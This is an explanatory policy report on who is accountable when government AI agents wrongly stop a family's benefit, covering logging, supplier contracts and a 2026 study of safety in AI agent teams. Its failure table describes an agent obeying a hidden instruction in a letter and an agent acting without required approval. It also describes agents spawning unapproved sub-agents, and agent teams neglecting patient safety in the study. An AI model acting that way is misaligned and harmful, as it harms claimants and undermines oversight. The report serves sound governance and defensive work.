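| Reviewer | Can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions (addendum) | Set points for intervention at the two highest levels | Team checks that users have the expertise and information (toolkit) |
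| Binding? | Policy yes, addendum no | Yes | Toolkit no |

In all three countries, the rules on AI identify the system owner more clearly than the decision owner. To find the decision owner, the benefits office has to check the law that created the benefit and its own written delegations, which show who may stop a payment.

### Whether agencies comply

The available evidence is mostly about what agencies publish. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to use automated decision-making. About four of them (17%) disclosed that they used it, and none had published a policy on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. For 74%, the reviewers could not tell from public information whether they used it. Some of those agencies may have the authority without using it.

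Australian agencies have also had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). An agency with a poor statement could still have an excellent system owner. But many agencies did poorly at publishing a statement, which is much easier than preparing someone to stop a faulty agent.

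In Canada, one goal of the review that led to the 2025 amendment was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Officials probably set that goal because they were not confident that departments were complying. They proposed that the responsible executive approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and submit it before the system goes live. This approval would at least show that the executive knew about the system.

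### Why chains of agents are hard to trace

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies published guidance on AI agents that includes a chapter on accountability. In its example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, it is hard to work out which agent or design choice caused the error because each agent made only part of the decision.

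One reason is that each agent may keep its own log. In the family's case, the evidence agent's log might show that it read 12 documents and reported "no longer eligible". The payments agent's log might show only a valid request to stop a payment. Both logs would be accurate, but neither would show that the evidence agent had misread a payslip or that the payments agent had relied on the mistake.

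An investigator has to match every handover in one log with an entry in the next. If each match is possible 95% of the time, independently of the others, the investigator could trace a chain of three handovers in about 86% of cases (0.95³) and a chain of ten in about 60%.

Running the chain again may not help, because the family might keep its benefit the second time. The model's output varies randomly, and by then the agents may have other material in their prompts and the records they look up may have changed.

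An agent may also create sub-agents to handle parts of its task. The payments agent could create one to check the family's earnings, and the office might never know it existed. If the office's log covers only the agents it approved, the sub-agent that made the mistake won't appear in it. The six agencies recommend barring agents from delegating work without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and the software records who granted what to whom.

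### What a usable log holds

An agency also needs to limit what it records. The six agencies warn that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. The Government of Canada advises departments to record the tools an agent used, its actions, any approvals, and the main inputs and outputs. It advises keeping the values that an agent passed to a tool only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. Payments meet that test, because an entry reading "amount changed" does not show that £250 became zero.

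Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is optional advice for agencies in New South Wales, recommends being able to export the whole sequence of inputs, actions and outputs, with times, in case someone challenges the result. To trace the family's stopped payment, the log would need to hold:

- a case number that every agent and sub-agent copies into every entry
- who or what requested each step, and whose permission it used
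- the model version, the full prompt (including prompts that agents wrote for one another) and the documents retrieved
- the old and new values of anything that changed
- each approval, with the reviewer's name, the time and what was on the screen
- every refusal and alert

A record of what the screen showed also protects the reviewing caseworker. If the screen showed only "earnings exceed limit", the office can't fairly blame them for missing a payslip that the software never displayed.

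The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests recording the model's step-by-step reasoning. This record can give investigators useful leads, but it is no more reliable than the model's other explanations, so they should give more weight to log entries from conventional software. The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

The office could test its log by giving someone outside the team a closed claim and asking them to reconstruct the decision from the log alone. If they can't do it for an ordinary claim, they are unlikely to manage it for a disputed one.

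### Supplier contracts

An agency can't assign responsibility for AI it doesn't know it has. The National Audit Office notes that ordinary office software now includes AI by default, and that other products run it in the background, where users may not notice it. The contract should require the supplier to say where it uses AI, for what purpose and whose model it is, and to give notice before switching on a new AI feature. The purpose matters because a client may approve AI for one task and receive work that used it for another, as the Australian government did with Deloitte.

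Canada's directive offers a strong model for audit access. Before the amendment, departments that bought proprietary software had to receive and safeguard every released version. The government also kept the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine it. These terms suit software that a department installs, but a company that runs a large language model on its own computers is unlikely to hand over a copy. An agency may have to settle for the right to test the exact version it used and clauses controlling when versions change. The agency should also require the supplier to preserve its own logs as soon as a dispute begins.

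A supplier's contract needs to set a deadline for reporting incidents and name the person to notify. Otherwise notice can arrive late or go to the wrong place, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. OpenAI was not acting as Services Australia's supplier, so a contract would not have helped in that case, but a supplier could be just as slow. The benefits office could require notice within 24 hours of the supplier suspecting a problem, including one that another customer found in the same model. If the 24 hours began only once the supplier had confirmed the problem, it could investigate for months before having to tell the office.

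Liability clauses determine who ultimately pays. The UK Government lists shifting liability to a third party among the ways to treat a risk, but also prompts teams to ask whether their arrangements for disputes achieve this. An agency that passes on the cost this way still keeps its duty to the family. According to the law firm Knights, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator makes organisations responsible for their automated decisions even when they use a third party's system. The family should therefore be able to claim from the office, which can then claim from the supplier.

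A cap on liability can leave the office paying most of the cost of a failure. Suppose the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee, £200,000, and a faulty update stops payments to 3,000 families. The office already owed the families the missed payments, so its extra costs are compensation and staff time. At £150 in compensation and £120 in staff time per family, these total £810,000, and the supplier would owe at most about a quarter of that.

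The supplier may also rent the model from another company. The office has no contract with that company, so the supplier must either obtain matching terms from it or carry the risk itself.

### A family's benefit stops

The payments agent could have stopped the family's benefit because of any of the five failures. The table assigns the work for each.

| Cause | Who should detect it | Who can stop the system | Who corrects and compensates | What proves the cause |
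|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraceable statement: the evidence agent reports a new job that no document mentions | Reviewer, when approving the stop | System owner; the reviewer can hold this claim | Decision owner restores the benefit; office compensates | The saved report, with no source for the job |
| Prompt manipulation: a former partner's letter contains a hidden instruction | System owner's security staff | System owner, or a duty officer after an alert | Decision owner; office | The original letter and the full prompt |
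| Model drift: an update makes the model misread irregular wages | System owner, by testing after the supplier's notice | System owner, by rolling back; supplier, by withdrawing the update | Decision owner; office, which may recover costs from the supplier | Version records, and both versions' results on the same claims |
| Overreach: the agent stops the payment without the required approval | System owner, from an alert | Conventional software, by blocking the agent; then the system owner | Decision owner; office, which may recover costs if the supplier's controls failed | The agent's permissions that day, and an action with no approval |
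| Unclear responsibility: two teams each assume that the other checks proposed stops | Decision owner, from complaints and audits | Head of the office, until someone takes on the check | Decision owner; office | Written delegations that name nobody for the check |

The decision owner restores the benefit whatever the cause, so the office can pay the family before it finishes investigating. If the stop lasts six weeks, the family is owed £1,500 and may also need to recover late-rent charges. If the office pays for two weeks while it investigates and the family turns out not to qualify, the office has overpaid £500, a much smaller harm than an eviction.

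The causes can also combine. A hidden instruction might succeed only because the agent had too much access and a hurried reviewer approved the stop. The investigation should be able to record all three causes, since fixing only the letter detector would leave the other two in place. The system owner then has to search the log for other families affected by the same faults, and the decision owner has to reopen their claims.

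### Owners who cannot act

If a system's named owner has no time, information or power to stop it, naming them only provides someone to blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who end up in this position by accident, but a careless agency could deliberately put someone there by adding their name to a form.

Digital NSW tries to protect owners' time by limiting each to three to five agents, unless the agency approves an exemption. That is better than no limit, but the number of agents is a poor measure of the owner's workload. If five agents each produce 20 alerts a day, and each alert takes six minutes to check, the owner needs ten hours a day to check them all.

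The people with authority over an AI system often aren't the ones who see its errors. A senior executive can shut down a programme but may never look at its logs, whereas a caseworker sees that one claim is wrong but can't tell whether hundreds of others are too. The Australian standard allows an agency to split accountability for an AI use between business and technology staff. This makes sense if the agency writes down where each person's responsibility ends. Otherwise, it recreates the problem of two teams each assuming the other is checking.

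The UK toolkit rightly requires teams to consider whether the people responsible have enough authority, staff and budget, and whether they can get the information they need. But teams answer these questions about themselves, and a drill would be harder to pass without real preparation. The Government of Canada suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix the problem and the number of cases affected. The benefits office could ask the system owner, without warning, to stop the payments agent. If the agent makes 500 changes in an eight-hour day and the owner takes three hours to stop it, it will make nearly 190 more changes. The office should repeat the drill when the owner is on leave, to find out whether the deputy can stop the agent.

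The objection is therefore a good reason to reject an appointment in name only, but not to leave the post empty. Without an owner, nobody has the job of asking for more staff or refusing to launch an agent that isn't ready. The office could let the owner refuse the role in writing until they have the time, information and power to do it. If a manager launches the agent anyway, the refusal will show that the manager took the risk.

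### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one member of a team of AI agents has both responsibility and power. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and their business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

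The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models, but only one and five points for the remaining two.

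Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to about four once the researchers accounted statistically for those three behaviours. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not vary the behaviours directly.

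They then tried several remedies. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work or report concerns to the manager. Appointing a safety lead that could change any file in the project worked better, though how much it helped varied by model. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a safety document written by the manager. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same combination brought four of the five models close to the single agent's level. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap between the team and the single agent in that task.

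The results are consistent with the case for giving an owner real power, but they are weak evidence about human offices. An AI safety lead has no other duties, no manager to disappoint and no career to protect, and it tends to follow the role in its prompt. A human lead might hesitate to overrule a colleague or delay a launch that a minister has announced. Few officials can rewrite any part of a colleague's work, as the AI lead could. All the agents were also Claude models. Diffusion of responsibility is plausible in human teams, since psychologists first studied it in experiments on human bystanders in the 1960s, but this study did not test the remedy on people.

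The study applies more directly to an agency's own teams of agents, but its remedy conflicts with least privilege. At the benefits office, a lead agent that could change anything could stop any family's payment by mistake, or because a letter contained an instruction to do so. The office could let the lead agent halt the other agents but not change a claim. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead agent with only that power.
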